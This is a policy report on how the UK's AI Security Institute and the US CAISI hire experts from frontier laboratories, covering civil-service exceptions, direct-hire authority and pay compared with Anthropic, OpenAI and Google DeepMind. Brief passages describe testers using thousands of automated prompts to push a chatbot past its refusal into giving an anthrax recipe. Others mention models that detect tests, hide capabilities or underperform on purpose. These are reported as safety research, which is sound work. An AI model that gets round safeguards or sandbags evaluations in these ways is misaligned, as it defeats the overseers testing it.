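# Recruiting AI experts from frontier laboratories: what national AI safety institutes show for an international inspectorate

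## The institutes and the inspectorate they are compared with

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, studies their risks and advises ministers. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A small number of companies, known as frontier laboratories, make the models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the people who know these models well work for the same companies, which pay them far more than a government does, so an institute faces a hiring problem before it can begin testing.

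An international inspectorate is a proposed multinational body whose staff would check that states and companies keep to an agreement on AI. It would have the same problem recruiting experts. No such body exists, so the institutes' experience since 2023 is the closest available evidence of how its recruiting might go.

### What an institute does

In the British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. An evaluation here means a structured attempt to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Early priorities included the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, harm to society, and the chance that people lose control of a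 system.

The New York Times described one such test in spring 2026. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the fault and reports back.

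Some of this work happens before the public can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but held it back, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

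The research side produces tools as well as papers. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, mentions Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. It also mentions more than £27 million in grants to over 60 outside teams working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended.

An institute's advice can reach the head of government. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but they stressed how uncertain they were. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and called for an international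 agreement. Byrne, one of those MPs, posted the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

### Why laboratory experience matters

DSIT argued that government testers were needed because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. This explains why a government needs technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers who test or study AI models, but not yet why some of them should come from frontier laboratories.

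Laboratory experience is useful to an evaluator partly because a test result depends on the tester's skill. DSIT's paper warned of an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. If the tester prompts a model clumsily or gives it poor tools, the model scores badly, and a low score on a dangerous task looks the same whether the model is incapable or was badly tested. People learn to get the most out of models by working with strong ones every day, and most of that work happens in the laboratories. Laboratory experience also helps when information is missing. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how the companies train their top models. Someone who has helped to train one can make a decent guess at what the company is leaving out, and knows what to ask for.

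This reasoning is partly inference, but the institute's senior appointments fit it. The AI Security Institute said in mid-2026 that its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Leung left her full-time post at the institute at the end of September 2026 and became its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

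The institute's technical staff also come from universities and non-profit groups. Xander Davies, who leads the team that simulates attacks on models, joined after Harvard and passed up a technology job in San Francisco. DSIT also argued that only governments can run tests touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A former laboratory engineer does not bring that knowledge. An institute seems to need a core of laboratory people among other specialists. How large the core must be is harder to say, and the institute's description of its technical staff gives no breakdown by former employer.

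### AISI and CAISI

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the British institute at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and was first called the AI Safety Institute. DSIT renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI, on 14 February 2025 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, 2025). The minister responsible told the UK Parliament in a statement that the new name better matched the team's focus on serious risks with security implications, rather than bias or free speech.

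DSIT was AISI's parent department until the summer of 2026. On 22 July the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

According to the June 2026 advertisement for a director, AISI has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. This is a better figure for the whole organisation than the "roughly 100 employees" that the New York Times had reported a few weeks earlier. The newspaper probably counted only the technical staff, since the AI minister, Narayan (2026), also spoke of over a hundred technical experts that October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

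AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, while The New York Times wrote of £360 million in government backing. At £66 million a year, £360 million would last about five and a half years, so the larger figure is most likely a total over several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million in October. Its effect on the yearly budget depends on how many years it has to cover.

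The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. From here on, "CAISI" means the American body under any of its names.

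NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, describes CAISI as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. NIST's description is more exact, and the Associated Press story notes that the head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director. The formal reporting line may matter less than it did, though. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

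CAISI does similar work to AISI but puts more weight on standards and on comparing American systems with foreign ones. It has six teams, which cover the security of AI agents, real-world use, chemistry and biology, cyber capabilities, assessment of frontier models, and partnerships with industry. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks. None of the teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

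Its allocation is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. One-ninth is slightly closer, since AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used. The extra British money will widen the gap.

NIST's careers page gives no headcount for CAISI, but the budget allows a crude estimate. AISI's £66 million is about £330,000 per staff member, with all spending included. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would support 20 to 25 people. The true number could well be higher, because CAISI can draw on the rest of NIST and may not pay for all its own computing. Even so, seventeen tasks is a lot for an organisation anywhere near that size.

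### The proposed inspectorate

An international inspectorate would work for several states, and its duties would depend on what their agreement prohibited. Inspectors might test models, go through training records, check what a large computing centre was running, or question a company's engineers. So far, such an inspectorate exists only in proposals. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects, with the authority to inspect systems and require audits. Burnham's proposal of 30 November 2026 is much vaguer. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, and one of its four principles is that independent experts can check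 whether developers are managing the risks. He told MPs that these experts might be based inside the laboratories. He has not settled whether they would work for an international body, national institutes or private auditors, so it is a stretch to call this a plan for an inspectorate.

Proposals at this stage tend to leave staffing for later, and early British factory law shows the risk of doing so. In the October speech, Narayan recalled that Britain had passed laws to protect children in factories before 1833, but that they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament then created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

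### How far the comparison holds

The institutes are good evidence of how well an inspectorate could persuade people to leave frontier laboratories for a public employer. An inspectorate would recruit from the same few companies and want many of the same skills. Its inspectors, like AISI's testers, would have to work out whether a model was hiding what it could do, and AISI already studies whether models detect a test and change their behaviour. AISI and CAISI are also public bodies with official pay scales, hiring rules and background checks, and an inspectorate would have some version of each. An engineer considering a large pay cut probably cares more about the work and the money than about how many governments back the employer.

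The analogy is weaker on powers. AISI is not a regulator, and DSIT said in its founding paper that the institute would not certify systems as safe or be responsible for decisions to release a model. Companies also work with CAISI voluntarily. The New York Times likened AISI to a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, but a weapons inspector normally has some right to be on the site, while AISI depends on companies choosing to let it in. Its testers then help those companies fix the problems they find. An inspector may have to deal with a company or government that has something to hide, and collect evidence that will hold up in a dispute between states. Some of the researchers who like working at AISI would dislike that job. Others might find an institute without legal powers frustrating and prefer the inspectorate, and the institutes' record cannot show which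 group is larger.

The comparison is also weaker where the answer depends on having one government in charge. A single state can change its own hiring rules, find the money and decide whom to trust with secrets. Britain has given AISI priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion and the backing of the Prime Minister's office. An inspectorate's members would have to negotiate such things, and some of them would be home to the laboratories under inspection. Existing international organisations are a better guide to these questions than either institute.

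The evidence is also limited because most of the public record comes from two institutes over about three years. They differ in budget, pay and political support, so if AISI has hired more successfully than CAISI, any of these could be the reason. The institutes are also not fully independent cases, because AISI shares its methods with its peers through an international network, as DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) describes.

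Much of the evidence comes from the institutes themselves. AISI's claim to have built the world's largest government technical team on AI safety and security appears in a job advertisement for a director. Its staff and funding figures are probably sound, since Parliament and auditors can check them. Its claims to have improved the companies' models deserve more caution, because outsiders rarely see what a company changed or why. There is less evidence about CAISI, and the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research.

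## Hiring quickly under public-service rules

In 2024 AISI took a hiring problem to the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator that checks that British civil servants are hired on merit. AISI was competing with AI companies for people who expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission gives no source for that figure, which seems fast even for a technology company, since most engineers have notice to serve. Civil service hiring, by contrast, could often take months, as Civil Service World had reported some years earlier in *Civil service recruitment rules eased to help plug Brexit skills gaps*.

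### Why open competition is slow

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must choose civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018), this means they must advertise the job publicly, let anyone apply, assess every candidate objectively and in the same way, and give the job to the best available person, judged against published criteria.

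The department first sets up a panel of at least two people, and the chair approves the role description, criteria, timetable, pay and advertising plan. The advertisement then has to run long enough to attract a strong field. The panel assesses the candidates, ranks those who are good enough and recommends the top one. It cannot finish the ranking until everyone has applied, so an excellent candidate who applies on the first day has to wait for the rest. Departments may recruit on a rolling basis instead, but they then have to make sure that nobody they hired did less well than somebody they turned down, which is hard to guarantee while applications are still arriving.

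The rules also make it hard for a department to court a particular person, while a laboratory competing for the same engineer can arrange a meeting with key staff and raise its offer in an afternoon. If a department lets one shortlisted candidate meet its key people, it must give the other shortlisted candidates the same chance. It also needs the Commission's approval before it can offer more than 20% above the advertised salary.

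### Exceptions and Class Approvals

Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission set aside open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. These appointments are called exceptions, but they are not rare. The Civil Service Commission (2025) counted 4,498 of them in its annual report for 2024–25, compared with 56,194 appointments through open competition.

Two of the ten permitted categories looked suitable for AISI. Exception 1 covers temporary jobs that are too urgent or too short for a full competition. Exception 4 covers highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks and that a competition would be unlikely to find in time. Each normally allows an appointment of up to two years.

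Departments can make most exceptions on their own authority, unless the salary reaches the minimum for directors (Senior Civil Service Pay Band 2), whatever the grade of the job. Owen, the Commission's chief executive, put this minimum at £97,000 in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. In 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised for a research scientist at £85,000 to £135,000, so a researcher who managed nobody could be paid as much as a director. Each exception at that salary would have needed its own business case and the Commission's approval.

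DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, argued to the Commission that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the jobs called for technical skills it could not find elsewhere in government. The Commission agreed to pilot what it called Class Approvals, which gave a department permission for a set number of exceptions before it knew whom it would appoint. AISI could then make an offer as soon as it found the right person, without going back to the Commission.

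In return, AISI had to keep to agreed types of role, put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, and report its appointments regularly. The allowance first covered only "a small number" of people, but the Commission raised it after AISI strengthened its procedures and reporting. The Commission's account of the pilot gives no figure for the original or the raised allowance.

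The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) gives the best public count of exceptions at AISI. It lists 33 people for April to September 2025, of whom 15 worked at AISI, including the heads of testing and alignment, several software and research engineers, and a chief information security officer. That is a lot for six months at an institute with just over 100 technical staff, and the true number is probably higher, because the list leaves out anyone paid below Pay Band 2 and anyone whose name the Commission withheld.

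All fifteen appointments were for 24 months under Exception 1, so an engineer deciding whether to leave a laboratory has no guarantee of a job beyond two years. To stay longer, a person needs another approval from the Commission or has to win an open competition. The rules let departments make some temporary staff permanent, but only in junior administrative grades. The Commission usually agrees to extensions. In 2024–25 it considered 49 requests to extend exceptions at this pay level, approved 41 in full and 6 in part, and refused 2.

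None of this required new legislation, because the 2018 Principles already let the Commission exempt whole classes of appointment in exceptional circumstances. The Commission says it has since extended the approach to other organisations, and it issued ten Class Approvals across government in 2024–25. One allows Australian personnel to work in Britain's nuclear submarine programme for up to five years, so that Australia can learn to build and run such submarines itself.

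The other 18 people on the 2025 list were all on secondment, so they have an employer to go back to. They included lawyers from private firms working at the competition regulator and academics at the Foreign Office. AISI uses the same power to fill the ordinary posts of a standing institution, which is more ambitious and harder to reconcile with the word "temporary".

The arrangement also depends on the Commission's trust in a particular department, and AISI has since changed departments. In its audits for 2024–25, the Commission rated DSIT's recruitment "fair" and the Cabinet Office's "needs improvement", one grade lower.

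### How AISI selects people

An exception removes the duty to hold an open competition, but AISI has still advertised jobs and tested applicants. Its 2024 advertisement listed the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)", which was accurate but unlikely to attract applicants. Outsiders could apply until 28 August. AISI sifted applications as they arrived, and candidates could then face a coding test with a 72-hour deadline, a first interview, a take-home technical test and three more interviews.

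AISI's current process, described in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, is similar. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leaders. AISI adjusts this process for each role and candidate. Applicants for other jobs have the same number of interviews and sometimes give a presentation or do a take-home task. AISI does not require them to answer in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), a civil service interview convention that outsiders may not know.

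Two tests and four interviews would be hard to fit into a week. AISI must then complete a criminal record check and basic personnel checks before anyone starts, and some jobs also need security vetting. The Commission does not say how long AISI's hires now take, so it is unclear how close AISI has come to meeting candidates' expectations. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, said the new process let AISI compete for sought-after specialists. She is probably right, but most of the people vouching for the process helped to build it or worked under it.

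The AI Security Institute (AISI) also looks for people before it has a job for them. Its *Expression of Interest* invites researchers and engineers to get in touch if they do not fit any of its current teams but have ideas for controlling and investigating AI agents more than a year from now. Recruiters will contact them if a suitable role comes up. AISI would have to advertise that role and rank every applicant under open competition, but could interview the person it already had in mind if it had room left in a Class Approval.

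### The American routes

CAISI's main way to hire quickly is direct-hire authority. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, can grant this authority for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. OPM has granted it for technical AI jobs through 2028, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration.

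An agency with direct-hire authority can skip the scoring, ranking and preference for military veterans that ordinary federal hiring involves. When CAISI advertised for a member of technical staff to assess frontier models, it promised to refer every applicant who met the minimum qualifications to the hiring official. It asked for a résumé of at most two pages and ignored anything beyond the second. It also asked four optional narrative questions, which it would not score. CAISI could extend the appointment up to four years without another competition, twice the normal limit for an appointment under a British exception.

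Parts of the older system remain. Applicants had to show IT-related experience in four competencies, including customer service, and could not substitute a degree for this experience. Well-qualified federal employees who had lost their jobs still got priority. New staff might have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they would lose the job unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them on would advance the public interest. That condition might make a researcher with a secure laboratory job hesitate. The advertisement describes a document review but no technical test, although CAISI may add tests and interviews later.

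NIST has a separate authority to hire critical technical experts. A bill Senator Todd Young introduced in February 2026 would extend it through 2035, according to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki.

Other routes suit people who would come for a short time or stay on their employer's payroll. LawAI, an AI law research institute, compared three of them in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). It focused mainly on crises, when the government might need outside experts within days, and considered only US citizens.

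| Route | Who can come | Who pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days with that employer | The government and the employer agree how to split the cost | No for-profit companies; two years, extendable once by up to two more; no supervising federal staff |
| Expert or consultant post | Anyone, including company staff and independent researchers | The government, up to about $163,000 a year, unless the person waives the pay | No work that regular employees do; no filling of staff shortages |
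| Schedule A, a set of job categories exempt from competitive hiring | Depends on the category; most include company staff | The government, on the ordinary federal scale | Some categories allow only 30 to 60 days, or 130 days, a year |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act works well for borrowing staff from a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models and could lend a researcher at no cost to the government. The government can't use the Act to borrow someone from a frontier laboratory because it excludes all for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations, which have a social purpose written into their legal form. A researcher who left a laboratory would have to work for a university or nonprofit for 90 days before the government could borrow them under the Act.

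Laboratory staff can take expert and consultant posts, but they could not simply join CAISI's model testing, because its regular employees do that work. Testing is probably what CAISI would most want from them. Schedule A places fewer restrictions on the work a person can do, but the government has to pay the whole salary and no laboratory can top it up.

LawAI's summary says that even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. Its detailed comparison gives that range for the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which sometimes takes a year, but gives "weeks or months" for Schedule A and says that expert posts could conceivably be quick to fill. The summary figure therefore looks too broad, though even the better cases take well over a week.

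LawAI suggests that Congress create a special authority for hiring AI security experts in a crisis, or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. It also proposes a reserve corps of experts who have already passed their checks. Mahmood wants a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" programme, modelled on one at the Pentagon, under which each agency could hire up to 20 people outside the normal rules on hiring and pay. Twenty people might nearly double CAISI's staff, if the rough estimate of its size from its budget is right, but the budget would have to grow too.

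The AI Talent Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in December 2025, focuses more on helping agencies judge candidates than on giving them new authority to hire. Agencies would set up teams to recruit and assess technical staff, and could share technical tests and lists of qualified candidates, according to Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent*. This may be the most useful of the proposals for a body like CAISI, which already has direct-hire authority. LawAI found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI specialists, and faster hiring does little good if the manager cannot tell a strong machine-learning engineer from a mediocre one. Mahmood also concedes that direct-hire authority makes it easier to choose among candidates, but that attracting them is the harder problem.

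### Speed against fairness

Open competition is meant to stop officials from giving jobs to friends and political allies. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reported that a handful of senior appointments of people with links to Britain's governing Labour Party led to accusations of "cronyism" in the summer of 2024. The row was about exceptions to open competition, the same legal route that AISI was using. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request that August reported 16 exceptions since the start of July, one of them at director-general level, and explained that many of the department's recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute. Unrelated appointments can therefore bring suspicion on the hiring of an institute that depends on exceptions.

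The Commission then looked at the 550 exceptions departments had made on their own authority in July and August. It was largely satisfied, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024), but some departments had made appointments for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. The Commission told departments to keep selection as open and merit-based as possible, to prefer short appointments, and to fill the post through full competition as soon as they could. By August 2026, about half of the organisations it regulates had fully adopted its recommendations and the rest had partly adopted them, according to its *Exceptions*. AISI's higher-paid posts fell outside the review, but the advice is a fair standard for them too. AISI does well on merit, given how much it tests candidates, but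 less well on length, since all fifteen listed appointments were for the full two years.

The Commission takes complaints about open competitions but not about appointments made by exception, so an applicant whom AISI rejected unfairly seems to have little recourse outside the department.

The Commission's strictness is hard to judge. In 2024–25 it received 126 requests for new exceptions at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold, approved 114 in full and 12 in part, and refused none. Either the check is weak, or departments drop their poor cases before submitting them. The second is plausible because the Commission encourages departments to talk to it early. With a Class Approval, though, the Commission agrees to the exception before anyone has chosen the person, so scrutiny depends mainly on the conditions and later reporting.

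Some critics think that the ordinary safeguards also lead to worse choices. Mahmood argues that American ranking rules, designed to prevent favouritism, now mainly cause delay. Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that name-blind recruitment and standard panels can make it harder to spot niche technical talent. Name-blind recruitment hides applicants' identities from the people sifting the applications, but some of the best evidence about an AI researcher is their published papers and code, which carry their name. A panel that asks everyone the same general questions may also miss a candidate who has done unusual work on, say, catching models that underperform on purpose. Wallich gives no figures, and it would be hard to count the people a process missed, but the mechanism is plausible.

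Anonymity and standard questions guard against interviewers favouring people they know, a bias to which this field is especially prone. Few people work in AI safety, so an interviewer who knows a candidate's papers will often know the candidate. Former laboratory staff may hire their old colleagues for good reasons and still end up with a team drawn from one or two companies. That is probably tolerable at AISI, which has no power to punish anyone. It would be a bigger problem for an international inspectorate, because a laboratory with none of its own alumni on the staff, or its home government, could use that fact to dispute a finding. One compromise would be to mark the technical tests blind and let interviewers see the candidate's publications only afterwards.

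## Setting pay against the laboratories

AISI's offers would be very low on the ordinary civil service scale. The highest base salary for its technical staff is £74,605, while Anthropic advertises safety research jobs in London from £260,000. AISI and CAISI can both pay more than their governments' normal rates, but neither matches the salaries at OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither can offer shares.

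### How AISI adds to the civil service scale

The AI Security Institute (AISI) splits each technical salary into a base salary and a technical talent allowance. The jobs are outside the government's pay framework for other digital, data and technology staff. AISI justified this in a 2026 advertisement by saying that the work needs deep expertise in frontier AI safety and in how advanced models work. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The pension column below applies the employer's contribution rate of 28.97% to the base salary.

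| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
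| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

The allowance adds at least 63% to the base salary and nearly doubles it at Level 7. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so someone who moves up from Level 6 to Level 7 gets a larger allowance but no extra pension.

AISI pays its 28.97% pension contribution on base salary only. For a candidate offered £145,000, that is about £21,600 a year, rather than the £42,000 or so they might expect from applying the rate to the whole salary. The civil service scheme is a defined benefit one, so employees receive a retirement income based on salary and length of service, not the contribution itself. Someone who comes for two years, the length of AISI's listed appointments by exception, will not build up much of that income.

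AISI's total salaries did not change between 2025 and 2026. In the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advertisement from 2025, the top base salary was £68,770 and the allowance £76,230, which also made £145,000. Base salaries rose by 8% to 12%, depending on the level, and AISI cut the allowances by the same amounts in pounds. A new recruit at Level 7 therefore received about £1,700 a year more in pension contributions than the 2025 figure of about £19,900, but no more in salary, while prices went up. AISI may raise individuals' pay within a level or promote them, but total pay at each level stayed the same while the laboratories were bidding harder for the same people.

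The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays some of its engineers more than it might pay its director. In June 2026 it advertised for a director, at £100,000 to £162,500, to co-lead the institute, advise ministers and handle relations with the intelligence agencies and foreign governments. A Level 7 researcher earns 45% more than the bottom of that range. The pension narrows the gap because a director's whole salary counts towards it, and the contribution on £100,000 is £28,970. Counting both salary and pension contribution, a director would need a salary of about £129,000 to match the researcher.

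An international inspectorate could copy this arrangement. A separate allowance lets an employer pay scarce specialists more without raising everyone else's pay scale, and the employer can reduce it if the shortage ends. It would be harder to get officials to accept that an engineer with no staff may earn more than a senior manager. Only one government had to accept this in Britain, but an inspectorate would have to persuade several finance ministries, some of which pay their own senior officials much less than £145,000.

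### The American ceiling

Most American federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades with ten steps in each. NIST has its own system, which CAISI describes to applicants as pay for performance. It replaces the grades with a few broad bands, so a manager can start a strong candidate well above the bottom of a band and raise their pay if they perform well.

CAISI's February 2026 vacancy for someone to assess frontier models covered two of these bands, ZP-IV and ZP-V. Applicants for ZP-IV needed a year's experience equivalent to grade 12 of the General Schedule, including technical AI research or building software. Applicants for ZP-V needed a year at the grade 14 level and experience leading technical teams. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) gave the salary as $121,785 to $197,200.

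The top of that range, $197,200, is a legal limit. Mahmood gives the maximum General Schedule salary for 2025 as $195,200, and $197,200 is 1% more, so it is almost certainly the same limit after the annual pay rise. NIST's bands therefore let people reach the limit sooner but do not raise it.

An agency can pay a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or up to 50% with approval from the personnel agency, OPM. It can also make yearly awards of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with the same approval. But a second cap, on salary and bonuses combined, was $250,600 in 2025, so someone already on $195,200 could receive at most another $55,400, or 28%. The 50% bonus is therefore of little use for the people CAISI would most want to keep.

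OPM could grant "critical position pay" for certain AI jobs, which Mahmood says would let their pay exceed the combined cap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks that to pay its senior researchers and team leaders enough, CAISI will need jobs outside the normal civil service rules or two other federal pay categories, SL for senior specialists and ST for senior scientists. The pay offered in the February vacancy stayed within the ordinary cap, even for people who would lead a team.

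AISI's £145,000 is about $193,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used for AISI's budget, so the two institutes' top advertised technical salaries are within about 2% of each other. AISI's budget is around nine times CAISI's yearly allocation, so money is probably not the main constraint on pay. More likely, neither government wants specialists to earn much more than the people who run its departments.

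### What the laboratories pay for similar work

Anthropic's alignment team in London is the closest comparison with AISI, because both are in the same city, pay in pounds and do much of the same work. Anthropic's researchers develop ways to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to get round the safeguards, and AISI also has a team working on this. In mid-2026, Anthropic advertised a salary of £260,000 to £370,000 for the role of *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

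Around the start of the year, Anthropic had listed the same job at £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares, so the maximum rose by £100,000 in roughly six months. That increase probably overstates how much pay rose, since the minimum went up by only £10,000 and Anthropic may have opened the job to more senior people. Still, the top of the range rose from 1.9 to 2.6 times AISI's highest salary.

Jobs building models can pay more than jobs making them safe. Anthropic advertises a salary of £260,000 to £630,000 for a *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling*, also in London, to work on the next generation of language models. AISI does not do this work, but people who have done it are very useful to an evaluator, as explained earlier.

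OpenAI offers $380,000 to $500,000 plus shares for a *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* in San Francisco, who builds tests of how AI agents behave and trains the agents to behave better. Applicants do not need a background in safety. OpenAI pays the same for research on cybersecurity risks from frontier models, which is close to the work of CAISI's cyber team, and $295,000 to $445,000 for work on reducing frontier risks.

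Google DeepMind's salaries are much lower. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* lists a salary of $174,000 to $253,000 in the United States, plus a target bonus of 15% and shares. According to Google DeepMind, a senior staff scientist working on the safety of its Gemini models gets $262,000 to $365,000, plus a target bonus of 25% and shares.

The table divides each laboratory salary by the highest technical salary at the institute in the same country (£145,000 at AISI, $197,200 at CAISI). It leaves out bonuses and shares.

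| Laboratory job | Salary | Multiple of the institute's top salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment, London | £260,000–£370,000 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Anthropic, model building, London | £260,000–£630,000 | 1.8–4.3 |
| OpenAI, agent safety, San Francisco | $380,000–$500,000 | 1.9–2.5 |
| OpenAI, risk mitigation, San Francisco | $295,000–$445,000 | 1.5–2.3 |
| Google DeepMind, safety engineer, US | $174,000–$253,000 | 0.9–1.3 |
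| Google DeepMind, senior safety scientist, US | $262,000–$365,000 | 1.3–1.9 |

These multiples understate the pay gap, because few people start on the top salary. The Anthropic alignment job would pay 2.4 to 3.4 times the £110,000 that a researcher in the middle of AISI's Level 5 earns. The Google DeepMind comparison also understates the gap. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026) requires a degree and two years of engineering experience for the same $174,000 to $253,000, whereas CAISI reserves its higher band for people who have led technical teams. Even so, a CAISI team leader near the cap earns a salary comparable to a Google DeepMind engineer's, but not to salaries at OpenAI.

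Shares make the gap far larger. OpenAI's employees, about 4,000 people, received an average of $1.5 million each in share-based pay in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). If the safety researcher on $380,000 to $500,000 received that average, their total pay would be $1.9 million to $2 million a year, about ten times CAISI's top salary.

Anthropic's figure comes from the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts average compensation costs at $106,920 per employee per month. That is about $1.3 million a year, six to seven times AISI's top salary. Anthropic's figure appears to include salary, shares and benefits.

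Both averages cover every kind of employee, and a few enormous awards can pull them well above what a typical person gets. The cost of shares in a company's accounts is also not cash paid to employees, and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Google's shares trade publicly, so an engineer there can at least see what theirs are worth. A fair summary is that OpenAI and Anthropic pay about twice the institute's top salary, and perhaps five to ten times as much once shares are added.

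Comparisons in this debate often mix salary with total pay, which includes shares. Mahmood compares the federal salary cap with median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers. That figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that normally counts shares as part of pay. Mahmood also cites a reported offer of up to $1.5 billion from Meta, but such offers are almost no guide to the pay of the engineers an institute might hire. They also don't always keep people for long. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, one year into a package reportedly worth over $1 billion.

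### What a larger American centre would cost

Two groups have estimated the budget CAISI would need to do everything the government has asked of it, or more. Both want CAISI to grow, so neither is neutral.

In 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated the staff needed for each of the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan, and checked its numbers with people at AI evaluation organisations. It estimated that a fully equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year, and a limited version $26 million. The limited version could run basic evaluations but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign governments. The institute puts CAISI's current funding at about $15 million, which is higher than the $10 million allocation because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The President's 2027 budget request was $27 million, about enough for the limited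 version.

The think tank adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then budgets 10% of the result for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. This implies that staff would cost about $65 million, or 77% of the $84 million total. The think tank assumes that everyone earns a salary of $195,200 but costs about $350,000 in all, since NIST also has to cover benefits, buildings and administration. Salaries alone would come to about $36 million, or 43% of the budget.

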